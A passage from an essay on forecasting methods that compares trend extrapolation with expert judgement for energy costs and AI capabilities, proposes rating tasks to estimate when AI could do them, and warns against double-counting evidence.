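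Meng and colleagues made the models' forecasts as if from various past years, then compared these and the experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The models' middle estimates were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. Both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies, probably because government policies and market changes had transformed the energy sector. Although the experts had been less accurate, they generally gave narrower ranges than the models for costs in 2030.

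The 2022 tournament, in which trend extrapolation did as well as the experts' combined forecast, supports the same conclusion. But extrapolation requires a measurable trend. Forecasters have decades of prices for solar panels and years of AI scores in mathematics and programming. For long-term memory storage, however, *A Definition of AGI* gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero. Extrapolating from those scores would predict zero forever, so the method isn't useful there.

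Experts may be more useful for describing a technology than for predicting it. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much engineers must adapt it to each site, instead of forecasting its costs. The researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for other technologies with similar ratings. When an earlier team tested the method on solar and wind power, 83% to 100% of its projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. This is less impressive than a small error would be, because wide ranges can overlap with actual costs without being precise, but the method does ask experts for something they can judge.

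A similar method could work for AI. Experts would rate a task by how easily a program can check the answer, how much recorded data exists, and how long it takes to find out whether the task was done well. Forecasters would then estimate when AI could do the task from the rate of progress on past tasks with similar ratings. Competition mathematics and a video editor's job would get very different ratings, and therefore different dates. The main weakness is that fewer past tasks similar to the editor's job have reliable measurements, so the range of dates for that job would have to be wide.

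Forecasters who combine trends with direct expert opinion also risk counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a trend gives an ability a 70% chance of arriving by 2030, and a survey finds experts agreeing as strongly as before, but that the ability won't arrive by then. Dividing the odds by 2.8 would lower the forecast to 45%. But the experts have seen the trend too, and their answers already reflect it to a degree nobody has measured. It would be safer to start with the trend and ask experts only for specific reasons it might break, such as a shortage of training data or a task whose results no program can check.
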